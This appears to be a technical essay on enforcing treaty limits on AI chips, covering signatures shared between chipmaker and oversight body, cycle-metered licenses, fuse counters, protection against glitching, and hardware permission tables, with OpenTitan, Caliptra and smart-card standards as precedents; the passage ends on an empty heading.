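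OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, handles transfers more strictly. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the current owner endorses the next owner's keys with a signature, so a stranger cannot take ownership by acting first. However, the chip's creator can also endorse a new owner, which again lets the chipmaker replace the second signer.

An oversight body would need a more rigid arrangement than either. The factory would burn a hash of the body's key into fuses, the chip would have no default state in which the chipmaker's signature alone was enough to start it, and the chipmaker could not use any of its own keys to erase the body's key. Losing the body's key would therefore be much more serious than losing an owner's key is today.

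### Requiring both parties

With those changes, the check on the policy-reading code could look like this:

```
function may_run(file, chip):
    if chip.body_key_hash is blank:                          return NO
    if hash(file.chipmaker_key) != chip.chipmaker_key_hash:  return NO
    if hash(file.body_key) != chip.body_key_hash:            return NO
    if file.security_version < chip.version_floor:           return NO

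    message = ("policy reader", chip.device_class,
               file.security_version, hash(file.code))

    if not verify(file.chipmaker_key, message,
                  file.chipmaker_signature):                 return NO
    if not verify(file.body_key, message,
                  file.body_signature):                      return NO
    return YES
```

Each party has its own signature slot, which no other party's signature can fill. The k-of-n count that Petrie and Aarne give for flexHEG updates instead requires signatures from any k of the n signers on a single list. If that list contains the chipmaker, the oversight body and an independent auditor, and k is two, the chipmaker and the auditor can approve an update without the oversight body.

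With any such list, a given party's consent is necessary only when k equals n, because if k is less than n, the other n − 1 signers can reach k without that party. A list of just the chipmaker and the body, with k set to two, gives the same result as the pseudocode above. But Petrie and Aarne allow updates to change the list and the threshold. If both parties later approved a third signer and left k at two, either could then be outvoted. Their sketch also identifies duplicates by the signer's name rather than its key, so a party listed under two names would count twice.

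A vote threshold is still useful inside the oversight body. Nine member states, for example, could require six votes to produce the body's single signature. The chip would check that signature, not the votes.

### What each signature must cover

Petrie and Aarne's sketch hashes only the firmware. That is fine for showing how to count signatures, but a signature on the firmware alone doesn't limit where or how anyone uses the firmware.

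Suppose the body signs a version of the policy reader with the cluster cap switched off, so that a laboratory can test 20 chips. If the signature covers only the code, an operator who obtains the file can run it on 20,000 chips. The signature should therefore also cover the class of device, or even the individual chips.

OpenTitan has a neat way to do this. In OpenTitan's *Manifest Format*, the signer can restrict an image to particular device IDs, manufacturing states and life cycle states (such as development, production or return for repair). OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* explains how the chip applies the restriction. It does not trust the values written in the file. It reads the real values from its own hardware and calculates

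digest = SHA256(usage constraints from hardware || rest of the image),

where || means that one string follows the other. On the wrong chip, the values differ, so the digest differs and the signature fails. The programmer doesn't have to write a separate comparison, which an attacker might find a way to skip. The pseudocode above borrows this idea by taking the device class from the chip and not from the file.

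The signature also has to cover a label stating the file's purpose. Suppose the body publishes two lists of firmware hashes in the same format, one of approved versions and one of banned versions, and signs both with the same key. Without a signed label, an operator could give the chip the banned list as the approved one, and the signature check would pass. OpenTitan's images carry a four-letter identifier for this reason, with one value for the boot ROM's extension and another for the owner's first program.

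The signature should also cover the version number. Otherwise, an operator could relabel an old, flawed file as a new one. Caliptra's signed header includes a security version number but has no field for device class. A chipmaker that sold both AI chips and network cards would have to add one or use separate keys for each product.

### Tying a policy to the firmware that reads it

A usage policy is a file of values, and its effect depends on the code that reads them. Suppose the body lowers the cap in the running example and signs a policy containing the line "max_cluster = 5000". The current firmware reads this as 5,000 chips. The chipmaker then releases new firmware for servers that hold eight chips each, and its programmers, perhaps by mistake, treat the same line as a number of servers. The policy has a valid signature from the body and the firmware has a valid signature from the chipmaker,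 but the cap is now 40,000 chips.

Old firmware may also skip a line that the body adds later, such as one that limits the total computation in a training run.

The body can prevent this by specifying in the signed policy which code should read it. The strictest way is to include the SHA-384 hash of that code, so that the chip rejects the policy if it has loaded anything else. The body would then have to issue a new policy for every bug fix to that code.

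A looser way is to include a format number in the policy and define every line of that format in a public document. The policy-reading code would have to reject any format it did not support and any line it did not recognize. This lets the chipmaker fix bugs without a new policy, but it relies on the chipmaker to follow the document correctly. If the body countersigns the code anyway, a format number is probably enough, because the body can check the code against the document before signing.

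The boot ROM, or other code that the chipmaker cannot change alone, has to make this comparison. The policy-reading code cannot reliably check itself, because a malicious version would report a match regardless.

Chips can also tie their secret keys to their firmware. OpenTitan derives secret keys using a 32-byte binding value in its signed manifest, and Caliptra derives some of its keys from hashes of its firmware, so different firmware can end up with different keys. The oversight body could use this to encrypt a license so that only a chip running the approved code could open it. That would help only if the license contained something the chip needed for large-scale work, because otherwise firmware that ignored licenses could do that work without opening one.

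### Classical and post-quantum signatures

Caliptra's classical signature scheme is ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme. A large enough quantum computer could work out an ECDSA private key from the public key, which comes with every firmware file. Nobody is known to have such a computer, but a chip may stay in use for many years and its boot ROM can never change. Petrie and Aarne also recommend quantum-resistant signatures for flexHEG, partly because AI might speed up progress in quantum computing.

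Revision 2.1 of Caliptra pairs ECDSA with one of two post-quantum schemes, ML-DSA or LMS. A fuse setting determines which of the two the chip accepts. Each party signs with both ECDSA and the post-quantum scheme, and the chip requires all four signatures. A forger would have to break both schemes, so the firmware stays protected if quantum computers break ECDSA or if someone finds a flaw in the post-quantum scheme.

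| Scheme | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| LMS | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes |

The keys and signatures of both parties total about 15 kilobytes with ECDSA and ML-DSA, or less than 4 kilobytes with ECDSA and LMS. Either amount is small for a data center chip. The ROM specification gives no verification times, but the chip makes these checks only when it starts or updates, so a short delay would not affect its normal operation.

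An LMS key can make only a fixed number of signatures, which matters more to an oversight body than to a chipmaker. Caliptra's settings allow 2^15, or 32,768, signatures per key, and give the chipmaker 32 keys and the owner one. That is plenty for firmware, but if the body used its single key to sign weekly licenses for 10,000 chips, it would run out of signatures in the fourth week.

The body would also have to keep a perfect record of which one-time keys it had used, because each LMS signature uses one up and using the same key twice can let someone forge a signature. If the body had signing offices in several countries, they would need to coordinate carefully. CHIPS Alliance recommends creating LMS keys on separate secure devices in different places, but this is difficult with only one key. ML-DSA has neither problem, which makes it the better choice for the body despite its size. OpenTitan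 pairs ECDSA with SLH-DSA, a scheme that resembles LMS but does not require the signer to keep such a record.

### Protecting the check from induced faults

An attacker with physical access to the chip may not need to forge a signature. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack called glitching, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment when it checks the signature. The processor may then skip an instruction or misread a value, and accept the replacement firmware.

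The usual defense is to repeat important steps and stop if the results disagree. CHIPS Alliance lists Caliptra's countermeasures as including redundant decisions, checking fuse values for errors before use, and monitoring the chip's environment. Caliptra's ROM also tests each cryptographic function on a problem with a known answer before using it.

A program that records success as 1 and failure as 0 is also vulnerable to glitches, because flipping a single bit turns a failure into a success. Caliptra's ML-DSA check instead returns hexadecimal AAAAAAAA for success and 55555555 for failure, which differ in all 32 bits. If a glitch flips only a few bits, the result matches neither value, and the program can treat it as an error. OpenTitan similarly uses hexadecimal 739 for true and 1D4 for false, which differ in eight bits.

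Two signatures do not automatically make glitching twice as hard. If the program combines both results into one final yes or no, an attacker only has to disturb that last step. An operator may also have genuine firmware from the chipmaker that the body has refused to sign, and would then need to defeat only the body's check, so that check needs at least as much protection as the chipmaker's.

Caliptra skips the comparison when the owner hash is blank, which would be especially dangerous here. An attacker who made the stored hash briefly read as all zeros could supply an owner signature made with their own key. The attacker could also interfere with the hash as it travels from the control unit to Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance already requires the control unit's ROM to read back the key hashes for debug unlock after locking them, and to halt if they have changed. The body's hash would need the same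 protection, and no value of it should disable the comparison.

Caliptra's threat model includes glitching from outside the chip's package, but not attacks in which someone removes the lid and works on the silicon directly. A government laboratory could do that, so the oversight body would need either the secure enclosure that flexHEG proposes or inspections good enough to detect opened chips.

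## How usage policies and licenses are checked while the chip runs

After startup, the oversight body's signature covers licenses and usage policies. In the reference arrangement, the chipmaker's firmware checks the signatures on both kinds of file and must then keep enforcing the files' contents for as long as the chip runs.

### Petrie's offline licensing design

Licenses could be checked through offline licensing, in which a chip does no computation without a license from a regulator, which here would be the oversight body. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update.

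Each license is a small signed file with three fields. The device ID identifies the chip that may use the license. The license ID is a serial number that increases with each new license. The allowance is the number of clock cycles the license permits, which is 10^15 in Petrie's example. Clock cycles are the regular ticks that synchronize a chip's circuits.

When the chip has finished secure boot, or has used up its previous license, the firmware looks for a new one in permanent memory and makes four checks:

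1. The device ID matches the chip's own ID. Without this check, one license could serve thousands of chips.
2. The license ID is higher than that of any license the chip has already used.
3. The allowance is reasonable, for example not negative.
4. The signature matches the contents of the license and the body's public key.

The third check guards against mistakes in the number the body signed. If the body signed −1, a program that expects only positive numbers could read it as an enormous allowance.

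If the license passes, the chip records the license ID and then adds the allowance to a meter. If it added the allowance first, an owner could cut the power before the chip recorded the ID and use the same license again. The meter falls by one with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it reports an error and stays halted until somebody supplies one.

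Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they closely track how long a chip has been in use. A chip may also have several clocks, which the firmware can compare to detect tampering. But cycles are a crude measure of work. An owner who slows the clock gets the same number of cycles spread over more days, and a cycle spent waiting for data counts the same as one spent training a model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists other things to meter, including arithmetic operations, memory transfers, energy, and data sent between chips, the last of which would be more useful for enforcing a cap on cluster size.

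### How many licenses a large site needs

Petrie does not give a clock speed. At an assumed 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, the example license lasts

10^15 / (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

A chip that runs all year would need about 54 licenses. A site with 100,000 chips would need about 5.4 million a year, or one every six seconds. A server can easily sign that many, but no committee could consider them one at a time. The oversight body would have to decide about owners or sites and let software sign the individual licenses, using a key that is either online or regularly used to sign large batches.

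| License length | Cycles allowed | Licenses a year for 100,000 chips | Licenses per chip in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.5 × 10^14 | 36.5 million | 1,825 |
| 6.8 days | 10^15 | 5.4 million | 268 |
| Three months | 1.3 × 10^16 | 400,000 | 20 |

Three-month licenses would cut the paperwork by more than nine-tenths, but the oversight body would lose most of its ability to act quickly. If it stopped issuing licenses, a chip that had just loaded one could run for another three months, long enough to do a lot of training.

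Long licenses also waste more when a chip restarts. In Petrie's design, the chip loses its meter reading when it loses power, and the rest of the license is lost too. A restart the day after loading a three-month license would waste nearly all of it. The oversight body would have to issue spare licenses, and an owner planning to break the rules would stockpile them.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests holding the balance in the chip's fast memory and copying it to flash memory (rewritable storage that keeps its contents without power) every hour or so. Writing every change to flash would be too slow and would wear it out. A capacitor stores enough charge to save the final balance if the power fails. The method is safe only if the owner cannot write to the flash from outside the chip.

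### Stopping an owner from using a license twice

Petrie's main defense is the rising license ID, which the chip can record in fuses. A fuse cannot go back from 1 to 0, so an ordinary binary counter would fail when going from 1 (written 01) to 2 (written 10), which requires clearing a bit. The chip can instead burn one fuse for each license.

Each new license burns a fuse, including any needed after a restart, so licensing uses up fuses quickly. Petrie guesses that existing chips might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits, and public documents do not give the number for Nvidia's H100. Twenty licenses of three months each would probably fit, but 268 shorter ones might not. A chip designed for licensing could have more fuses.

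Flash memory has more room, but an owner who can write to it can restore its old contents, erasing the record of any licenses used since. Signing the record doesn't help, because the old copy also has a valid signature. Burning a fuse is permanent, but it takes a higher voltage than the rest of the circuit, and an attacker might disable that voltage supply. The chip should therefore read the fuse back to confirm that it burned before granting any cycles.

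A rising ID suits an air-gapped site, one with no connection to outside networks. Scher and Thiergart point out that someone can carry the licenses in on a physical drive. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction.

An owner can stockpile licenses and use them in order after the body has stopped issuing new ones. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the body require attestation that a chip has used its earlier licenses before issuing it more. At an air-gapped site, someone would then have to carry those reports out as well as bringing licenses in.

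The chip could instead generate a large random number, called a challenge, for each license. The owner passes this number to the body, which signs a license valid only for that number. The chip then discards the number, so the license cannot be reused and no fuses are necessary. Petrie (2025) calculates in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance of a new 128-bit number matching an old one would be about 1 in 10^25.

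Stockpiling is much harder this way, because the owner cannot collect licenses for numbers the chip has not generated yet. The owner could still request licenses faster than the chip used them and let the allowance build up in the meter, but the body would see the requests, and the surplus would disappear at the next restart.

The random number generator becomes a target, since an attacker who can make it repeat a number can reuse the matching license. Petrie would combine several sources of randomness to make this harder. A more ordinary problem is a power cut at the 100,000-chip site, after which every chip would need a fresh reply from the body before it could work. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup, but a long license does not help a chip whose meter has just reset to zero.

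Random challenges are also awkward for air-gapped sites because data has to leave the site. One 128-bit number per chip totals only 1.6 megabytes for the whole site. Petrie's 2025 design, which puts many separate license checks on each chip, needs about 10 kilobytes, apparently per chip, or a gigabyte for the site per renewal. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so a guard inspecting the drive that carries them out could not tell whether someone had hidden secrets among them.

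A chip with a secure clock can reject stockpiled licenses once their expiry dates pass. The clock needs a battery to keep running while the chip is off, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* warns that an owner might slow the clock by changing the temperature or interfering with its power.

An expiry date alone does not prevent an owner from reusing a license. If a license allows 10^15 cycles and expires on Friday, the owner could use all the cycles, restart the chip and load the license again, repeatedly until Friday. The oversight body could avoid this by dropping the cycle count and letting the chip run until the expiry date, because reloading the license would then give the owner no extra running time.

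The random challenge seems best for connected sites because it needs no fuses and lets the body see every request. Air-gapped sites probably need rising IDs, plus an expiry date if the clock is good enough.

### Licenses and usage policies

A license determines whether a chip can run, but in Petrie's basic design it does not limit the chip's workloads. The example's 10,000-chip cap would therefore go in a usage policy.

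Licenses and usage policies also give the body different kinds of power. Each license is for a specific chip, so the body can grant licenses to one owner and refuse them to another. Aarne and Petrie call this discretionary enforcement and acknowledge that a government could abuse it. A policy signed for a whole class of chips applies equally to all their owners.

Owners may also want to reuse an old policy. If the oversight body lowers the cap from 10,000 to 5,000, the old policy file still has a valid signature, and large sites would prefer it. The chip needs some way to reject the old file, such as a minimum policy version stated in each license. Even then, an owner with a three-month license might be able to keep the old cap for up to three months.

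The simplest policy is a list of numbers, with a permitted range for each one written into the firmware. The firmware might accept any cluster cap from 1,000 to 100,000 chips, so if an official typed 1,000,000 instead of 10,000, the chip would reject the file. The chipmaker could test both ends of the range before releasing the firmware, and a diplomat could read the policy without knowing how to program.

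Enforcing even a single numerical limit can require a lot of code. Suppose the policy limits a training run to 10^26 arithmetic operations. The run is split among chips, and adding up their totals can count the same work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B does another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

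Under one proposal, each chip's guarantee processor would keep a separate count for every chip whose work contributed to its data, and send the list of counts with its results. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes. In the reference arrangement, the chipmaker's firmware would have to keep and send these counts.

An owner might also stop just below the limit and bring the half-trained model back as "outside data" for a new run. Petrie and Aarne would delay the use of outside data, perhaps by three months, unless an auditor had vouched for it. Ten runs of 10^26 operations would then involve nine delays, totaling more than two years.

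A policy could instead contain code, which would let the body write rules that nobody had thought of when the chipmaker wrote the firmware. But the body would then in effect be releasing its own firmware. It would need programmers who understood the chip, the chipmaker would want to check their code for bugs, and owners would worry about what the code could read or send out. Splitting the signatures was meant to avoid most of these problems.

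Enforcing rules through code may also achieve less than its supporters hope. Aarne and Petrie point out that a ruleset enforced entirely on the chip is in effect a program that decides whether a computation is dangerous. Often the danger comes from what someone does with the results. A drug company and a poisoner could run the same chemistry model, and the chip would do the same arithmetic for both.

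Numbers within fixed ranges are therefore the better starting point. The oversight body would have to wait for the chipmaker to write code for each new kind of rule, but both sides would know what they were signing.

### The chipmaker's firmware does the counting

If the chipmaker released firmware that counted only every second clock cycle, a license for 10^15 cycles would last 13.6 days instead of 6.8. The license would still pass all four checks, because the body's signature protects the number in the file but not how the firmware counts toward it. The firmware could also let the chip keep running after the meter reaches zero.

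The central weakness of the arrangement is that the body signs the limit, but the chipmaker's firmware does the metering and halting. Petrie says that chipmakers should probably not decide who gets a license, because they have a conflict of interest, though they could distribute licenses that the regulator had approved. The same conflict applies to the meter, which chipmakers control under this design. Petrie recommends outside audits, attempts by independent researchers to break the system, and rewards for finding flaws.

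The chip's owner may also attack the meter. AI chips already have performance counters, which programmers use to diagnose slow code. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. They also note that the H100 has no built-in tamper-proof log and that its firmware is closed to outsiders.

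Petrie's defense is to take several readings, compare them, and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagree. That could catch an owner who had tampered with one of the meters, but not a dishonest chipmaker whose firmware both took and compared all the readings.

Measurements from outside the chip would be more independent. Petrie and Aarne say power use is hard to falsify without physical changes, and mention an existing flexHEG prototype that measures it in fine detail. Monfared and colleagues tested methods that don't require trusting the host or the GPU. A remote computer sends the GPU a task, such as multiplying large matrices, and times the answer. A slow answer suggests the GPU is busy with something else.

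These timings are meant as rough indicators of use, not to prove or enforce anything. The tests could help the oversight body check an owner's reports about chips it already knows of, but an owner with an unlicensed chip would not connect it to the test.

Petrie's 2025 design instead moves the counting and halting out of the firmware and into thousands of small circuits spread across the chip. Each circuit checks licenses independently, keeps its own usage count, and controls a simple but essential operation, such as steering data left or right. When a circuit's allowance runs out, that operation stops and the chip's results become useless.

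Even 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding logic. Later firmware could not change how the circuits count, though the chipmaker would still have to build them correctly. So far this is only a design. It covers only licenses, and Petrie leaves finer control over workloads to future work.

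### What engineers have built

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware-only proof of concept might take three months and a more robust version six. Petrie also suggests that the work might be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the firmware would not have to distinguish between kinds of workload. Scher and Thiergart think that licenses added to current chips through firmware are very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state, although security cameras and other ways of revealing tampering might make them effective. Counting operations on the chip is still a proposal, and Ansari calls it the most technically ambitious of the monitoring ideas.

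A prototype from November 2026 tests some of the same logic on a much smaller accelerator, which multiplies matrices for a small language model. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) put a hardware gate between a processor and this accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. To start a job, the processor normally writes 12 values into the accelerator's control registers, including where the data is and how large the matrices are. The gate stops the processor from reaching those registers.

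A separate authority, running on another circuit board, encrypts the 12 values and attaches an unencrypted sequence number and an authentication tag. If anyone changes the values or the number, the tag no longer matches. The gate holds back the whole job until it has checked the tag and confirmed the sequence number is higher than any it has already accepted. It records the number before it releases anything, much as Petrie's chip records a license ID before adding to the meter.

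In testing, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs, none of the 12,600 jobs that El-Hadedy had altered, and none of the 2,100 exact repeats. After every rejection, the next approved job ran normally. The gate added about 10 microseconds to the start of each job. Typical jobs ran for 0.7 or 2.1 milliseconds, so the delay was at most about 1.4% of their running time. El-Hadedy did not measure how long the authority took to prepare and deliver an approval. A formal proof covers cases that the tests could not easily produce, such as a command that arrives while the gate is busy.

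El-Hadedy's work is good evidence that a second party's approval can control an accelerator without changes to the accelerator's design. It is weaker evidence that an oversight body could control a chip held by a hostile owner. The gate and the authority share one secret key, so anyone who extracted it from the gate could approve their own jobs. The gate also loses its sequence number when it resets, and relies on trusted software to load a new key each time. El-Hadedy did not consider physical attacks.

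Approving every job in a large data center would also be a huge task. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an AI accelerator might run ten separate programs a second. If each needed its own approval, the 100,000-chip site would need a million approvals a second, compared with one license every six seconds under Petrie's design.

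## Limits built into the hardware on what each key can order

A valid signature proves which key signed a command, but the chip must also check whether that key is allowed to authorize it. If a thief steals the oversight body's key and signs an order to erase the firmware on 100,000 chips, every signature will be valid. The chips should still reject the order, because the oversight body never needs to erase firmware.

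If the chip keeps its permissions in updatable firmware, whoever holds the update key can rewrite them, and so can eventually order the chip to do anything. To make a permission permanent, the designer has to put it in the boot ROM, or in fuses that the boot ROM reads, where updates can't change it.

### Storing permissions in fuses

Suppose the chip has three fuses for each type of command. Burning the first makes the chipmaker's signature compulsory, burning the second makes the oversight body's compulsory, and burning the third blocks the command for everyone. When a signed command arrives, the boot ROM reads the three fuses for that type and checks for every signature they require.

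Because fuses are permanent, burning another one can only add a requirement. A command that needs the chipmaker's signature could later be changed to need both signatures, or be disabled, but one that needs both can never go back to needing one. A command with no burned fuses would need no signature, so the boot ROM should treat that as a manufacturing fault and halt. The factory should also lock the fuses after setting them, because an attacker who could still burn them could permanently block every command, though they would gain no new powers.

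The table below covers fewer than 20 types of command, so storing it takes at most 60 fuses. A designer could write the same table into the boot ROM instead. Every chip of that design would then have identical permissions, and nobody could misprogram one at the factory, but correcting an error would mean making new chips.

The boot ROM runs only at startup, so this works best for commands that can wait for a restart. OpenTitan handles ownership changes in a similar way. The owner leaves a signed command in memory and restarts the chip, and the startup code checks the command. Licenses and policies arrive while the chip is running, and in the reference arrangement the policy-reading code checks them. The table therefore limits them only if neither party can replace that code alone.

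Designers could also build permissions into the circuits that perform the chip's computations. Petrie suggests that the thousands of small license-checking circuits in the 2025 design could one day require approval from several independent parties. Firmware could not remove a signer from such a chip. But Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the circuits could block legitimate use, and an update could not repair them.

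### A permission table

No existing chip is known to have the permissions below. They are one way to apply the reference arrangement, with the oversight body countersigning the code that reads the policy.

| Command | Chipmaker alone | Body alone | Both together | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load firmware | Ordinary firmware | – | Policy-reading code | A new boot ROM |
| Change policy | – | Values within fixed ranges | New kinds of rule | Values outside the ranges |
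| Raise the version floor | For ordinary firmware | – | For policy-reading code | Lowering any floor |
| Issue a license | – | Up to a fixed maximum | – | Above the maximum |
| Open debug unlock | – | – | One named chip at a time | – |
| Replace a key | Its own working keys | Its own working keys | A root key, if the chip has a spare slot | – |
| Disable permanently | – | – | – | Any chip |
| Change this table | – | – | – | Any entry |

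The firmware row follows the reference arrangement: the chipmaker can still fix ordinary bugs quickly, and neither party can change the policy-reading code alone.

The body's main job is to change values such as the cluster cap, and a chipmaker with a veto could delay a lower cap to protect its sales. A new kind of rule needs new policy-reading code, which both parties must already sign under the first row.

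If someone sets a chip's version floor to 900 when the newest firmware is version 12, the chip will never start again. The chip should therefore raise a floor only as far as the version it has already started successfully. With that restriction, the chipmaker can safely control the floor for ordinary firmware by itself. The floor for policy-reading code needs both signatures. Otherwise, the chipmaker could retire the version the oversight body trusts, forcing the body to either approve a new one or let chips stop working.

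Licenses should need only the oversight body's signature. If the chipmaker had to sign too, it could cut off a customer over an unpaid bill, or its home government could order it to cut off a rival. But the body's power should also be limited. *Resourced Authority* proposes a layer on the accelerator that enforces β ≤ Γ, where β is the budget in a license and Γ is the maximum for any license. If Γ were 10^16 clock cycles, or about 68 days of running at 1.7 gigahertz, a thief with the body's key could not sign a license lasting decades. The chip should apply Γ to the total balance on its meter, since an owner could otherwise load 50 stolen licenses in a row. *Resourced Authority* describes the layer as programmable, though, so Γ is permanent only if nobody can reprogram that part.

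Debug unlock needs the most care because it switches off the normal protections. In OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, the chipmaker controls the secret unlock token, which is different for each chip. Before the chip enters the debug state, the hardware erases the owner's code and data. The chip's secret keys also depend on its state, so nobody can recreate the old keys and the chipmaker cannot impersonate the owner. Once unlocked, the chip can never return to normal service.

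These precautions protect an owner's secrets from the chipmaker. They would do less for an oversight body, because an AI chip that has lost its secrets can still multiply matrices, and an owner and a cooperating chipmaker might unlock thousands of chips. The chipmaker and the oversight body should therefore both have to sign each unlock order, and each order should cover only one named chip. The hardware could also burn a fuse that cuts the unlocked chip's fast links to other chips.

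OpenTitan has a stricter option, a production state in which nobody can ever unlock debug access. That would be safer for a treaty, but the chipmaker would have trouble diagnosing failures, and a site with 100,000 chips would have many. OpenTitan provides no temporary debug access for chips in service, because an outsider could use it to take over a chip without the chip's processor detecting it.

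Each party can replace its everyday keys by signing with its root key. Replacing a root key should require both parties, because a thief with one stolen root key could otherwise install a new one and lock out the rightful holder. The drawback is that either party could refuse to help the other replace a stolen root key.

No key should be able to disable a chip permanently. OpenTitan has a command that does this, so that factories can scrap faulty parts. The command works from any manufacturing state, without the owner's consent, and is designed so that nothing can stop it once it is correctly issued. In a treaty chip, it would let whoever controlled it permanently disable the chips in a country's data centers. The oversight body can already stop large-scale work by withholding licenses, and it can reverse that decision later. Requiring both the chipmaker and the body to sign the command would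 not reassure a state that expects the chipmaker's home government to side with a majority on the body.

Some of these commands can also have the same effect as others. If both parties replaced the body's root key with a random number, the chip would never accept another license, which would end large-scale work on it just as a disable command would. Designers would have to check combinations of commands as well as individual ones.

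### OpenTitan's separate keys

OpenTitan's chips are much simpler than AI accelerators, but their design already divides powers between a chipmaker, called the silicon creator, and an owner. The creator signs the first updatable stage of startup code, and the owner signs everything after it.

The owner's own powers are also divided. A draft of OpenTitan's transfer protocol describes four types of key:

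- The owner key signs the chip's configuration, which lists the other three.
- Application keys sign firmware, and the owner can assign each one to production, development or testing.
- The unlock key opens the chip to a new configuration or a new owner.
- The activate key confirms the change after the new firmware has started successfully. If the firmware fails, the chip goes back to the old configuration.

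The owner can then protect each key according to the damage it could do. OpenTitan suggests keeping the owner key offline and requiring several people to agree before using it, while the activate key could be online. An oversight body could similarly keep its root key in a vault and use it to authorize two working keys, one for policies and one for licenses. The license key would be in constant use, but someone who stole it could not change the cluster cap.

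OpenTitan's draft calls the unlock key "very powerful" and defines four update modes, three of which limit what the key can do. In Open mode, the key can release the chip to any new owner. In Self mode, it can only let the current owner change the configuration. In NewVersion mode, it cannot unlock the chip at all, and the chip accepts a new configuration only if the current owner has signed it and its version number is higher. SelfVersion mode combines Self and NewVersion.

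According to OpenTitan, the creator can endorse a new owner only after the current owner has unlocked the chip, and the creator cannot unlock it itself. A product can also have one fixed owner, with transfers switched off.

However, that protection depends on code that the creator signs. Software manages the locked or unlocked state, which is recorded in rewritable flash memory. On a chip with a fixed owner, the creator-signed startup code contains the owner's keys, so the creator could apparently replace them by releasing a new version. An owner who bought the chip from a reputable company may not mind, but an oversight body would need its key, and the rule protecting it, to be in fuses or the boot ROM.

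### Controlling authorities on smart cards

Smart cards are a closer precedent for sharing control with an outside body. One card can contain applications from several companies, such as a payment program and a transit pass, and companies other than the card's issuer may have some control over them. GlobalPlatform's *Card Specification* (2018), published by an industry organization founded by payment and communications companies, defines 20 privileges for dividing control. Each outside party can have a security domain, a compartment on the card that holds its keys, and the card grants privileges to that domain.

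The same domain cannot hold certain privileges together. For example, a domain that needs signed permission to change the card's contents cannot also check such permissions, so no company can approve its own requests.

The specification also provides for a controlling authority, "an entity independent from the Card Issuer and Application Providers" that enforces security policies. If the authority's domain has a privilege called Mandated DAP Verification, the card will not load any application without the authority's signature on a hash of the application's code. (DAP stands for Data Authentication Pattern, which here means that signature.) An authority in this role is called a verification authority.

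When someone tries to load an application, the card looks for a domain with this privilege and checks that the file includes a signature for it. The domain verifies the signature against the hash that came with the request. After the whole file has arrived, the card calculates the hash itself and compares the two. If any step fails, the card abandons the load. The issuer therefore cannot add an application alone, even though it owns the card. The required signature closely resembles the countersignature that an oversight body would put on policy-reading code.

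Mandated verification applies only to loading, though, so the authority has no say when someone deletes an application. By default, the issuer's domain has 13 of the 20 privileges, including Global Delete, which lets it remove any application. Security domains count as applications, and GlobalPlatform's rules for removing them make no exception for a controlling authority. The issuer could therefore delete the authority's domain after removing everything associated with it, and the card would no longer require the authority's signature to load applications.

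The requirement also takes effect only after the authority's domain has its keys, which the authority has to work with the issuer to load. Separate configuration documents, rather than the specification, determine whether anyone can change a domain's privileges later. A controlling authority could therefore have a real veto on one card and almost none on another that follows the same standard.

### Who can change the table

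The other rows of the permission table depend on the last one, because updates in Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG design can rewrite the approval rules. Suppose nine states control the chips and an update takes six votes. Six of them could sign an update that removed the other three and lowered the threshold to four. Four of those six could then sign another that removed the remaining two. Both updates would be valid, and four states would control chips that nine had agreed to control together.

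More generally, if a command needs k_c signatures and changing the table needs k_t, the real protection for that command is

min(k_c, k_t).

If raising the cap requires all nine states but changing the table of required signatures requires only six, then six states can change the table to lower the requirement and then raise the cap themselves. If the table is stored in firmware that the chipmaker signs alone, the chipmaker can change any entry to require only its own signature.

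Building the table into the hardware prevents this, but it also makes any mistakes in the table permanent. If the oversight body dissolved, nobody could give its powers to a successor. If the chipmaker went bankrupt without passing on its keys, nobody could fix the firmware.

Fixing the table of what each key can order in hardware seems the better choice. AI chips age quickly, and the next generation could have a better table, so mistakes would fade as older chips are replaced. A group that seized control of an updatable table, by contrast, could keep control through every later update. New members can still join the oversight body without any change to the chips, because the body produces a single signature.

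As a compromise, a chip could reject any change to its table for three years and then accept one that both parties had signed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes similar binding commitments, in which owners commit their devices to a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot back out early. The chip would need a clock that the owner could not tamper with.

### Fixed ranges for policy values

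A policy value can have a permitted range, such as 1,000 to 100,000 chips for the cluster cap. The chipmaker can widen that range if it is stored in ordinary firmware, but nobody can widen it if it is stored in fuses.

The lower end of the range is hard to set because it has to remain suitable for years. If the hardware allowed no cap below 1,000 chips, and better algorithms let developers do with 900 chips what once took 10,000, the oversight body would want a lower cap but could not set one. A range wide enough to allow for this would give owners less protection.

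One solution is to have two ranges. The fuses would hold a very wide one, perhaps 100 to 1,000,000 chips, to stop the worst mistakes and abuses. The policy-reading code would hold a narrower one, which the two parties could change together. Both can cover only quantities the chip can measure. *Resourced Authority* likewise says license budgets must be in units such as arithmetic operations or running time, because a chip cannot attest to "abstract compute".

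### Baseline rulesets

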